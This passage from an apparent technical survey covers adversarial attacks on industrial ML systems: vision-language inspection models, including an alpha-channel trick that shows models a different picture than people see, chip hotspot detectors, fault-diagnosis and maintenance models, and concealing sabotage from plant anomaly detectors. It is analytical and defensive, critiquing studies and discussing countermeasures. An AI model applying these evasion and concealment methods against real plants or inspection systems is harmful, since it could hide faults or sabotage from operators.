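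### Inspectors that describe what they see

Vision-language models take a picture and a text instruction, so a plant can check for a "missing capacitor" without collecting photographs of that defect. *Analyzing VLM-Based Approaches for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. *GenAU* (2026) presents a model that also marks the defective pixels and outputs the type of defect and an explanation.

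These models have weaknesses even without an attack. Most shrink the picture to 224 or 336 pixels across, which can erase a small defect, as *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) points out. General-purpose models also write fluent reports with wrong maintenance codes or references to nonexistent procedures.

An attacker may not need the language part at all. Vision-language models first pass the picture through a vision encoder, which turns it into numbers, and many use an encoder that anyone can download. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a white-box attack on the encoder alone. The attacker chooses a target and adjusts the picture until the encoder's output resembles the output for that target:

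minimise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − E(x′)‖, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here E is the encoder, x the original picture and x′ a picture of what the attacker wants the model to see. In one example, a model described a military tank as an ambulance. In a factory, x would be a scratched part and x′ a good one. The encoder's outputs for these two pictures are already almost the same. That might make the attack easier, because the attacker has little distance to cover, or harder, because the model's decision already depends on a small difference. Nobody seems to have tested the attack on an inspection task. GenAU would be an interesting target because its score combines a map of the defect with the model's written verdict, and an attacker might have to change both.

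### Hiding a picture in the transparency layer

Some image formats, such as PNG, store a fourth number for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This number, called alpha, gives the pixel's opacity, from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for solid. A program that displays the picture blends it with a background:

seen = A · I + (1 − A) · B

A is alpha, I is the stored colour and B is the background, which is 1 for white. Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, used this to store one picture for people and another for models. They put the model's picture in the colour layers and solve the equation for the alpha values that make a person see something else:

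A = (1 − seen)/(1 − I)

For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the model's picture and a person should see 0.7, alpha is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Alpha cannot exceed 1, so the picture people see must be at least as bright as the hidden one at every pixel.

The attack needs no gradients from the model and no queries to it. It relies on software that discards an image's alpha (transparency) channel and passes only the colours to the model. Xia and Chen found that most of the 100 models they examined do this. All 20 people in their test identified the pictures as what the attack intended humans to see. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the idea to video.

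Jiang and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a screw thread and showed the altered files to ChatGPT-4o, Kimi and DeepSeek-VL2, all since superseded. ChatGPT-4o described one as "a light-colored puppy close-up photo" and another as a forest. The models were right about the colours they received, which did show a puppy and a forest. By the definition at the start of this report, this is more a substituted picture than an adversarial example.

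The tests on YOLO and on a network that generates artificial defect images were poisoning attacks. For YOLO, Jiang and colleagues mixed altered and normal training images in a ratio of 8 to 2. If the ratio lists altered images first, as it appears to, four-fifths of the training set was altered, and a drop in accuracy is to be expected.

### Does discarding transparency stop the attack?

The vulnerability of other inspection models depends on the attack, and neither industrial study clearly distinguishes between the attacks. Jiang and colleagues define an attack that changes only the alpha (transparency) layer, but the attack they carry out puts a decoy, such as a picture of a cat, in the colour layers.

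| What the software does with alpha | If only alpha has changed | If the colour layers hold a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Discards it | The model gets the original photograph, so the attack fails | The model gets the decoy, so the attack works |
| Blends the picture with the viewer's background | The model gets the altered picture that a person sees | The model gets the picture that a person sees |
| Feeds it to the model as a fourth input | The model may be misled | The model may be misled |

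Discarding alpha therefore defeats the first kind of attack and is exactly what the second kind needs.

Fu and colleagues reported that under attack their thread detector found only 13% of defects, and fewer than 2% of the boxes it drew were correct. They say this happened because most industrial models accept all four layers. But they based their own tool for detecting the attack on the assumption that models discard the alpha layer, and a standard YOLO network accepts only three layers and would return an error if given four. They also give two different sets of scores for the detector before the attack. It found 96% of defects in one and 79% in the other.

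Their measurements also suggest a decoy. They describe a perturbation with strength and opacity both typically below 0.1, but in their example the mean squared difference between the model's picture and the human's is 0.2054. The square root of that is 0.45, so the two pictures typically differ by almost half the brightness range, which is more than a faint overlay can produce.

### A detector for something simpler to check

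Both studies propose the same way of catching these files. It computes the picture a model would receive and the picture a person would see on a white background, and compares them in two ways. One is the overlap of their brightness histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness level. The other is the mean squared error (MSE) between them. Jiang and colleagues combine the two into a score:

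score = (1 − overlap) + MSE

For one altered screw picture, the overlap was 0.011 and the MSE 0.125, which gives a score of 1.11, above the alarm threshold of 0.406. On 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered images, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.998, missed 4.6% of the altered images and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the normal ones. It takes less than 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

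The false alarms are odd, because a photograph with no transparency has an alpha of 1 everywhere, which makes the two pictures identical and the score exactly zero. A normal image can set off the alarm only if it contains transparency, and a photograph from an inspection camera should contain none. A plant could instead reject any file in which alpha is below 1 anywhere. That would catch every attack of this kind, including the 4.6% that the detector missed, with no false alarms on ordinary photographs.

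Jiang and colleagues rate their detector as moderately to strongly resistant to adaptive attacks but report no experiments with such attacks. The easiest way to evade the detector is to leave alpha at 1 and perturb the colours with PGD, which gives a score of zero.

Industrial cameras do not measure transparency. They normally deliver greyscale, raw colour or RGB data, and where a camera offers a four-byte pixel format, the fourth byte is usually filler. Fu and colleagues describe their cameras, lights and control computer in some detail but mention no transparency data. JPEG and BMP files, which many stations save, normally have no transparency (alpha) layer, according to Xia and Chen. An attacker would have to put PNG files into a folder the model reads, and anyone able to do that could just as well replace a photograph of a bad screw with one of a good screw.

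A decoy makes more sense in training data. A person labelling images would see a scratched thread and mark the scratch, but the model would learn to apply that label to a different picture. Plants that buy labelled images or collect images from suppliers should check the alpha channel before labelling them or training on them.

### Chip layouts, where every change must obey design rules

Chipmakers inspect designs as well as products. The patterns on a modern chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so some parts of a design are prone to printing errors. Engineers call these parts hotspots. Physical simulation finds them accurately but slowly, so researchers have trained convolutional networks to find them faster.

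*Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical vendor who sells a block of chip layout and wants to hide its hotspots from the buyer's network. The vendor cannot add faint noise, because each point of a layout is either filled or empty. Moving the vias, the vertical connections between layers, might break the circuit.

The attack instead adds assist features, small rectangles that designers already use to improve how nearby shapes print. Each rectangle had to be 40 nanometres wide and 40 to 90 nanometres long, and had to sit at least 40 nanometres from any other and at least 100 nanometres from a via. For each permitted position, Liu and colleagues added up the gradient over the rectangle. They tried the 180 most promising positions on the network, kept the best and repeated this up to 20 times.

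With white-box access, the attack fooled a small network on 498 of 500 hotspot layouts, using 5.3 rectangles on average and changing 0.3% of the area. It fooled a larger network 85.5% of the time. A black-box version, which tried every permitted position, fooled the larger network 93.3% of the time but took 15 times as long.

Because assist features improve printing, some of the added rectangles could have repaired the hotspot, which would make the network's new answer correct. Liu and colleagues therefore reran the physical simulation. In the white-box test on the small network, 84.4% of the layouts that fooled it were still hotspots. This put the true success rate at about 84%, and at about 66% for the larger network. Few studies of inspection models check whether the right answer has changed, but here the check lowered the success rates noticeably.

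Even before the attack, both networks missed more than a quarter of hotspots and raised false alarms on 28% of sound layouts. A network with over 90% accuracy on another dataset was also vulnerable, but the information needed to repeat the simulation was missing in that case.

Retraining made the small network less vulnerable to this attack. Liu and colleagues attacked the training layouts, kept the altered layouts that the simulation confirmed as hotspots, and trained the network on them with the correct label. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 73.6% after one round and 37.2% after two, with no loss of accuracy. This was a fairer test than the one on the Philips images because they computed new attacks on each retrained network. However, they did not try the exhaustive black-box search on the retrained networks, and that had been the stronger attack on the larger network.

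The buyer also has a defence that most factories lack, because the physical simulation gives the right answer however the rectangles are arranged. Running it on a random sample of the layouts that the network passes would expose a vendor who hides many hotspots. Liu and colleagues planned to study poisoned training data next. Little public work seems to have followed on evasion attacks against hotspot detectors.

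Little also seems to have been published on attacking wafer-map classifiers. A wafer map shows which chips on a finished wafer passed their electrical tests, and the pattern of failures, such as a ring or a scratch, can suggest which machine caused them. *SemiFA* (2026) mentions a public collection of 811,457 such maps from a real production line. An attacker would have to change individual test results from pass to fail or vice versa, so the natural way to limit the attack is by L0, the number of entries changed. A wrong label could send engineers to the wrong machine while the faulty one keeps running, but it would not cause a bad chip to be shipped, because the electrical tests have already determined which chips pass.

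## Can small sensor changes mislead fault diagnosis and predictive maintenance?

Small sensor changes can mislead both fault diagnosis and predictive maintenance models on stored data. In a simulated chemical plant, shifting every reading by 1.5% of its standard deviation cut the accuracy of fault-diagnosis networks from about 0.90 to between 0.50 and 0.71. Researchers have also made healthy engines look close to failure and damaged bearings look sound. But nearly all of these experiments changed recorded numbers. The only experiment described here that took place in a working factory used loosened bolts, a displaced sensor and a magnet, with no computed perturbation.

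### A simulated chemical plant

According to *AADMIP*, a paper on attacks and defences in industrial processes, plants have usually diagnosed faults with simple logical rules since programmable logic controllers (PLCs) were introduced. A rule can raise an alarm when one pressure passes a limit, but it works poorly for a fault that appears only as a pattern across many instruments. Neural networks are meant to recognise such patterns.

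The network diagnoses faults by classifying a sliding window of recent readings from every sensor. It gives each window one label, either "normal" or a fault number. When the next readings arrive, the window moves forward by one time step and the network classifies it again.

Most researchers test such models on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulation that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. *Learning the Non-linearity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes its five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. They turn four reactants into two products, with one by-product and one inert component. The simulation records 52 variables: 41 process measurements and 11 that the control system adjusts, such as valve positions.

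Pozdnyakov and colleagues used an extended version of the dataset with 28 types of fault, 100 simulated runs of each, and 2,000 time steps per run. Each network receives a window of 32 time steps for 52 variables, or 1,664 numbers. They scaled every variable to a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of ε = 0.05 lets the attacker change a reading by up to 5% of its standard deviation. For a temperature with a standard deviation of 2 °C, that is 0.1 °C.

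They trained three networks: a two-layer one (MLP), a recurrent one that reads the window step by step (GRU), and one that slides filters along the time axis (TCN). Their accuracy on unaltered data was 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90, respectively.

### Five attacks and plain noise

The table shows the GRU's accuracy without any defence. Only the surrogate attack and random noise do not use the network's internals.

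| Attack | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| FGSM through a surrogate | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| PGD | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| DeepFool | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

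The first row is surprising because random changes of only 6% of a standard deviation cut accuracy from 0.91 to 0.54. The TCN fell to 0.55 and the MLP to 0.76. The scaling probably explains this. Some faults push a variable far from its normal value, and if the standard deviation includes those runs, 6% of it may be more than the variable's entire normal fluctuation. A network that relies on such fine detail would struggle in a real plant even without an attacker, for example when an ageing thermometer becomes slightly inaccurate.

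The results at large budgets therefore reflect the fragility of the networks as much as the strength of the attacks. The results at ε = 0.015 are better evidence of what the attacks can do, because noise of that size harmed none of the three networks, while every computed attack did a lot of harm. Whether a real instrument's noise would hide a change that small depends on the instrument. For a temperature with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the change is 0.03 °C, which many industrial thermometers could not measure reliably.

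Pozdnyakov and colleagues built the surrogate by training an MLP on the target's inputs and outputs. At ε = 0.03, perturbations computed on the surrogate left each network's accuracy within 0.03 of its accuracy under white-box FGSM. At ε = 0.30, they cut the target MLP's accuracy to 0.31, compared with 0.46 under white-box FGSM. A surrogate attack that does more damage than a white-box one is a familiar sign of misleading gradients, so the white-box figures for the target MLP may understate its weakness.

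Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between missed faults, false alarms and one fault mistaken for another. An operator would care a great deal about which of these the attack had caused.

### What protection cost

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested five defences and a combination of two of them. In adversarial training, half the training data were attacked windows. An autoencoder rebuilt each window before diagnosis, and quantisation rounded each reading to a fixed number of levels. Gradient regularisation penalised the network during training if a small change in input sharply changed its output. The fifth defence was defensive distillation, an older method that Carlini and Wagner had broken on images. The combination used adversarial training with FGSM and quantisation to 256 levels.

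The table gives accuracies for the TCN. For regularisation and distillation, the first column is the accuracy under the weakest random noise, which should be close to clean accuracy.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.06 | PGD, ε = 0.30 | Surrogate, ε = 0.30 | Carlini and Wagner, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
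| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Quantisation, 32 levels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Combination | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Adversarial training with PGD was the only defence that worked against every attack tested, but it makes the network less accurate when there is no attack. The network would then misclassify 23 of every 100 windows of sensor data, up from 10.

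Training on FGSM examples with ε fixed at 0.1 takes less computation and kept clean accuracy at 0.90, but the network was still vulnerable at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.2. Any change of up to 0.05 is also a change of up to 0.1, so a network that tolerated the larger budget would also tolerate the smaller one. This network had apparently learned to recognise FGSM perturbations of one particular size. Drawing ε at random from a range fixed the problem but lowered clean accuracy to 0.78.

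Pozdnyakov and colleagues recommend the combination, which lowers the TCN's clean accuracy by only one percentage point, but they acknowledge that strong PGD defeats it. Results in their appendix suggest a further weakness. With the MLP, the combination scored 0.83 against white-box FGSM at ε = 0.06 but only 0.55 against FGSM examples crafted on a surrogate model. An attacker using a surrogate has less information and should not do better, so part of the apparent protection is gradient masking. The same pattern is even clearer with distillation.

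Carlini and Wagner's attack, like DeepFool on the Philips soothers, barely crosses the decision boundary, so rounding can undo it. Quantisation's good result against this attack is therefore less reassuring.

### Fifty-two channels or one

An intruder could alter all 52 channels at once from the server or network link where the readings come together before they reach the diagnosis model. Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider their attacks quite feasible for someone with access to the data exchange system.

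Doing this in the field would take much more work. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes a common layout in which sensors spread over a large area report to a PLC in a guarded building. An outsider might reach a few of the instruments but not the PLC. The 11 adjusted variables also do not come from field measurements.

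Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, studied an attacker who can change only one variable and cannot see inside the model. The choice of variable depends on a Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output i)/∂(input j)

Engineers often reduce many sensor readings to a two-dimensional plot, where normal operation and each fault form separate clusters. The attack uses the Jacobian to find a variable whose change is hard to see in such a plot.

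On the Tennessee Eastman Process, the one-variable attack succeeded almost as often as the strongest gradient-based white-box attack, which changes every variable. On Steel Plates, a dataset of measured surface defects, it succeeded more often. An attacker who can change every variable can also choose to change only one, so with the same limit per variable, the best attack on all variables must do at least as well as the best attack on one. The higher rate on Steel Plates therefore means that either the single variable was allowed to move further, or the white-box attack missed perturbations that would have worked. The first possibility matters in practice because a plant's simplest checks flag large jumps in a single reading.

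Zhuo and colleagues also trained classifiers on their one-variable examples, which defended efficiently against the attack and improved the classifiers' accuracy. The broader adversarial training in the 2024 benchmark lowered accuracy, but the two results do not conflict, because resisting changes to one variable at a time is easier.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) tests attacks on four neural networks that replace slow simulations of heat and coolant flow in nuclear plants. The attack uses trial and error to choose 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 102 inputs to replace, and keeps each new value within one standard deviation of the mean. The paper argues that no detector that checks each input separately could tell these values from normal readings.

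That is true of a detector that checks only whether a value is common. It is less convincing for one that remembers the previous value, since a jump of a whole standard deviation between readings would look odd in a temperature that changes slowly. The paper also claims that the altered inputs stay within the range of combinations in the training data, but this doesn't follow from each value being common. If two thermometers on the same pipe always agree, a high reading on one and a low reading on the other may both be ordinary values, but the pair never occurs.

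### Making a healthy engine look worn out

Predictive maintenance models often take a similar window of sensor readings but return a number, such as how many more cycles an engine can run. An attacker can delay maintenance by raising this number or bring it forward by lowering the number.

*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) describes early attacks of this kind on turbofan engine data. With ε = 1.2, the root-mean-square error was 33 cycles under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 54 under the basic iterative method. For one engine, a convolutional network's estimates kept declining along the usual curve but made the engine look far healthier than it was, so someone watching the trend would have had little reason to be suspicious.

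*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes an attack on a recurrent network that estimates remaining engine life, trained on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated turbofan data. The network's estimates were normally off by about 13.5 cycles. Adding the same universal perturbation to every 30-cycle window from 100 test engines shifted the estimates by 65 cycles on average, and 70% of the windows from healthy engines triggered a call for immediate maintenance.

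Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 4%, but when Arunkumar and colleagues computed new perturbations against the retrained network, the attack succeeded on 49% of healthy windows. A statistical detector of unusual inputs stopped the original perturbation every time, but failed 50% of the time when the attacker accounted for its threshold.

Their own check uses physics. Remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle. The monitor takes up to 30 estimates it accepted earlier, subtracts from each the cycles that have passed since, and finds the median. A person must review any new estimate that is too far from this median. There is an allowance for fairly new engines, whose estimates the model caps at 125. If the median is 80 cycles and the threshold is 18, an estimate of 15 triggers a review, while an estimate of 65 passes.

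An attacker with one attempt could then cause a false alarm on only 4.6% of healthy windows, and the monitor sent 2.7% of unattacked windows to a person. But every estimate the monitor accepts becomes part of the history, so an attacker can lower the estimates a little at a time and bring the median down with them. This worked on 64% of healthy windows. Both attack figures are worst cases, because they assume the attacker can place the estimate anywhere the monitor allows, within a limit, even if no sensor perturbation could produce that estimate.

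In the same study, the language model Qwen3-14B turned the estimates into maintenance decisions. When its prompt included the decision rule, the universal perturbation led to a harmful decision in 54% of the cases where one was possible. Without the rule, the attack had no effect, but only because the model ordered an overhaul in all 300 cases even without the attack.

### Bearings that sound healthy

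Engineers usually diagnose bearing faults from vibration data, and the neural networks used for this are also easy to fool. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan (2021) greatly reduced the accuracy of six such networks with small perturbations, and proposed normalising the data as a defence.

An engineer who doubts a diagnosis will often look at the signal's spectrum, which shows how strongly the machine vibrates at each frequency. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, found that this check exposes ordinary attacks such as PGD and FGSM. In one of their two datasets, healthy bearings had peaks near 4.2 and 8.4 kHz. When these attacks made a network classify a damaged bearing as normal, the signal still lacked those peaks.

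Their own attack tries to supply them. It maximises the network's error plus a second term:

β · max( ‖F − φ_true‖² − ‖F − φ_wrong‖² + ξ, 0 )

F is the spectrum of the altered signal, φ_true is the average spectrum for the bearing's real condition, and φ_wrong is the average spectrum for the condition the attacker wants to imitate. The constant ξ is a margin, and β weights the whole term. Maximising the term moves the altered signal's spectrum away from φ_true and towards φ_wrong.

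Lee and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who computes perturbations on one network and uses them on five others. They used a public dataset from Case Western Reserve University and recordings from their own test rig, with four conditions: normal and three kinds of damage. They scored the networks by F1, which is 1 for perfect diagnosis. When the attacker aimed for a chosen wrong condition and used a network called WDCNN as the surrogate, the results were:

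| Dataset | F1 under PGD | F1 under the frequency attack |
|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Own test rig | 0.81 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.68 |

Plain PGD hardly transferred on the first dataset, so a plant that tested its model only with PGD through a surrogate could have concluded that the model was safe. The frequency attack loses its advantage when the surrogate and target are alike. On the test-rig data, PGD reduced F1 to zero between two similar recurrent networks when the wrong condition was chosen at random, while the frequency attack left it at 0.34 to 0.38.

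Lee and colleagues scaled each signal to run from −1 to 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.1, or 5% of the full range. A damaged bearing produces sharp spikes that set this scale, so a change of 0.1 could be comparable to the ordinary vibration between them. A perturbation within this limit can cancel a vibration at a single frequency only if the vibration's amplitude is below about 0.13 (4 × 0.1/π). An attacker can therefore add the peaks of a healthy bearing more easily than erase a strong sign of damage, and an engineer who looks for the damage would still find it.

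### A magnet on the fan

Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, experimented on a 7.5 kW fan motor in a Greek factory that makes staple fibre. During scheduled production stops, they interfered with the motor in five ways and recorded its vibration, speed, current and temperature. They then used four networks, which they had already trained to recognise three faults, to diagnose the recordings. The table gives the most common diagnosis from the most accurate of the four networks.

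| Intervention | Most common diagnosis | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved 5 mm and turned about 15° | Normal | 50% |
| Motor mounting bolt loosened | Cracked support | 67% |
| New bearing fitted on a worn shaft | Normal | 69% |
| Bearing cap loosened | Bearing fault | 61% |
| Small magnet stuck to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89% |

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues count these as physical adversarial attacks that confused the model. But some of the answers they treat as confused look right, because an impeller with a magnet on one side is unbalanced and a loose bearing cap is a bearing problem. Also, nobody computed these changes to fool the network, so they are closer to sabotage or careless maintenance than to adversarial examples.

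The worn shaft is the worrying case because the network mostly classified a machine in poor condition as normal. Moving the sensor did not change the motor, but 36% of the resulting diagnoses were of a cracked support that did not exist.

Retraining the last stage of the network on labelled recordings of the interventions let it tell faults and interventions apart with 96.5% accuracy. However, the training and test recordings came from the same five interventions on the same motor. A magnet of a different weight, or a sensor moved the other way, would be a harder test.

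### Soft sensors

Some quantities are too slow or expensive to measure continuously, such as a product concentration that a laboratory analyses a few times a day. A soft sensor is a model that estimates such a quantity from readings the plant already has. To maximise the model's error, an attacker would need the true value, which is unknown when the estimate is made.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* (2022), by Kong and Ge, describes an attack that needs no label because it directly pushes the soft sensor's estimate up or down.

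Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues report that the resulting perturbations were smooth and plausible enough to deceive operators. They also describe KAGAN, a 2024 method by Guo and colleagues that trains a network to generate realistic perturbations using knowledge of the process. *A Novel Adversarial Attack Method for Time-Series Regression Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacking program improves by trial and error, to attack models in industrial digital twins.

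A false estimate can change the process itself if a controller acts on it. Suppose the soft sensor underestimates the amount of product and the controller raises the reactor temperature in response. The real readings then change, and the perturbation has to keep working on the changed readings. A stored dataset cannot reproduce this, because its recorded temperatures stay the same whatever the model outputs. The next laboratory sample would also reveal a large error, so the attack would go undetected only until then, unless the false estimate stays within the error that the plant already tolerates.

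## Can an attacker hide a disturbed process from a learned anomaly detector?

An attacker often can, at least in water plants. Researchers have falsified a few sensor readings to hide most of a real disturbance from detectors trained to recognize normal operation. In the fault-diagnosis tests on the Tennessee Eastman Process, the attacker only changed a model's inputs. Here the attacker also disturbs the process, for example by opening a valve to overflow a tank, and uses false readings to keep anyone from noticing. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges, likewise changed their speed and reported false readings.

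### How the detector works

Sensors, pumps and valves connect to PLCs, which report to the SCADA system, where the anomaly detector usually gets its data. A common design is the autoencoder, described earlier. Its score at each time step is the average squared gap between the reported readings and the rebuilt ones:

error = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the reading from sensor i, x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value and n is the number of sensors. Levels, flows and pressures depend on one another, so the network rebuilds them well only when the relationships between them match those in the training data. The detector raises an alarm when the error, averaged over a short period, exceeds a threshold θ. In one published version, 99.5% of the errors on the training data fall below θ.

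Suppose a plant has 80 sensors, θ is 0.005, and a typical reading differs from its rebuilt value by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is then 0.04² = 0.0016, which is below θ, so there is no alarm. A disturbance makes two sensors differ from their rebuilt values by 0.6 each, which raises the error to 0.011 and sets off the alarm. Falsifying one of the two lowers the error to 0.006, which is still above θ. Falsifying both brings it back to 0.0016. Because the detector averages squared errors, a few badly rebuilt readings account for most of the total, so an attacker may need to falsify only those few.

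The example leaves out the difficulty that each false reading is also an input to the network, so it changes the values the network rebuilds for all the other sensors.

### Four constraints on the attacker

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes four ways in which hiding a disturbed process from a detector differs from fooling an image classifier. An attacker can change every pixel of an image, but an intruder in a plant may control only the sensors that report through one PLC. The false readings must also be consistent with the true readings the intruder cannot change, and with the readings just before them. The attacker has to lower the detector's reconstruction error, because there is no wrong label to aim for. Finally, the attacker must calculate each false reading before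 the next one is due, using data that could not be known in advance.

In general terms, the attacker solves

minimise over δ: (1/n) · Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))²

while changing at most k of the n readings, and stops once the detector reports "safe". The budget is k, an L0 limit. No ε keeps each change small, so a false reading may be far from the true one as long as it looks normal. This stretches the usual definition of an adversarial example, but it suits a control room where nobody sees the true value.

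Erba and colleagues compared three attacks. A replay attack replaces current readings with ones recorded on an earlier, normal day. Their white-box attack uses the detector's errors to find the most suspicious readings and searches for more normal values to replace them. Their black-box attack needs only recordings of normal operation, which it uses to train a separate autoencoder. This autoencoder makes disturbed readings look normal without querying the detector.

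### Four sensors out of 82

The main test used recordings from WADI, a small water-distribution plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. The recordings cover 82 sensors over 14 days of normal operation and two further days with 15 attacks. The table shows the detector's recall, the share of time steps under attack that it flagged. Recall was 0.68 without concealment.

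| Sensors the attacker controls | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Those on one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The best-known result is the fall in recall from 0.68 to 0.12 with four sensors. It assumes an attacker who knows the detector fully and happens to control the right sensors. Erba and colleagues picked the four afterwards, separately for each attack, from those that the unrestricted attack had changed most often. The last row, where recall was also 0.12, is more realistic because an intruder is more likely to take over one controller than to choose sensors from all over the plant.

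A recall of 0.12 means that the detector flagged 12% of the time under attack, not 12% of the attacks. If it flags 12% of a ten-minute disturbance, the alarm sounds for 72 seconds, which may be enough for an operator. The same recall could also come from catching some attacks in full and missing others completely. A count of attacks that never raised an alarm would have been more useful.

The black-box attack was weaker than the white-box attack on WADI but matched it on BATADAL, a second dataset from a simulated water network with 43 variables. When the attacker controlled every variable, both attacks cut recall from 0.60 to 0.14. The black-box attack still cut it to 0.22 when the attacker's autoencoder was trained on only 5% of the normal data. The same false readings also reduced the recall of detectors built on two other types of neural network, from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18.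 Keeping the detector's design secret would therefore have given the plant little protection.

### When replay gives the attacker away

If an attacker controls every sensor, replaying earlier normal readings is the simplest and most effective way to hide a disturbance. If the attacker can replay only some of the sensors, replay can make the disturbance easier to detect. For example, if the level sensor shows yesterday's half-empty tank while the flow meter correctly shows water pouring in, the combination is more anomalous than the disturbance alone. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 variables raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94.

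Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises more alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. This fits their BATADAL results fairly well, but their WADI results less well. On WADI, replay raised recall only when it covered between 15 and 60 of the 82 sensors, and replaying four sensors lowered recall to 0.44. Even on BATADAL, replaying the variables from a single PLC cut recall to 0.36, perhaps because those sensors depend mostly on one another, so their readings stayed consistent. A plant should not count on partial replay raising alarms.

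### A test on the running plant

Erba and colleagues then installed the detector at the WADI testbed and trained it on 15 hours of normal operation. Over another seven hours of normal operation, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. They then disturbed the process in five ways, for between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five disturbances when they were not concealed, but none when either of the two computed attacks was used to conceal them.

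The water and the disturbances were real, but the researchers simulated falsifying the readings and let the attacker change all of them. The test therefore shows that the attack's calculations can keep up with a live process, but not that an intruder could gain the access needed to use them, or that falsifying four sensors would have been enough. The black-box attack was fast enough, at about 5 milliseconds per time step. On the recorded WADI data, which has one reading a second, the white-box attack averaged 0.6 seconds and probably missed some deadlines.

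### Flat lines and random noise

A detector that has learned how a plant behaves should flag readings that no plant could produce. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested this in *No Need to Know Physics* on four detectors from leading security conferences, none of which uses deep learning. They replaced the readings during an attack with each sensor's average value, with random noise around that average, or with a replay of recorded readings. All three are crude, and the attacker can prepare them in advance. The table gives recall when the attacker controls every reading that the detector uses.

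| What the detector does | Before | Constant | Noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares one sensor's recent pattern with normal patterns | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Checks rules mined from all the sensors | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Predicts one sensor from its own past | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Classifies three sensors at two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the four detectors failed to flag constant readings. The rule-based detector missed them because many of its rules apply only when something changes, such as a pump starting. Falsifying four of the 43 variables was enough to cut its recall to 0.01. Noise initially failed against two of the detectors, but reducing its spread by a fifth cut the third detector's recall to 0.05. The rule-based detector's recall also fell to 0.05 when the noise was combined with nonexistent pump and valve states, because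 no rule covered them.

The fourth detector, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), failed completely only when all three sensors were replayed. With two replayed, its recall was still 0.77. When Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without the later moment, a constant signal defeated it. When they retrained it on one sensor at two moments, all their signals defeated it. Its resistance came from checking several sensors together and over time.

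Erba and Tippenhauer conclude that the other three had not reliably learned the physics of the process. They seem to have learned which values are common, which is much easier. The comparison has weaknesses, though. The researchers had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and could not reproduce the rule-based one's original results on two of its datasets. A recall of 0.28 before any attack is also a poor starting point. The detector that withstood the attacks monitored only three simulated sensors and was never tested against a perturbation computed against it.

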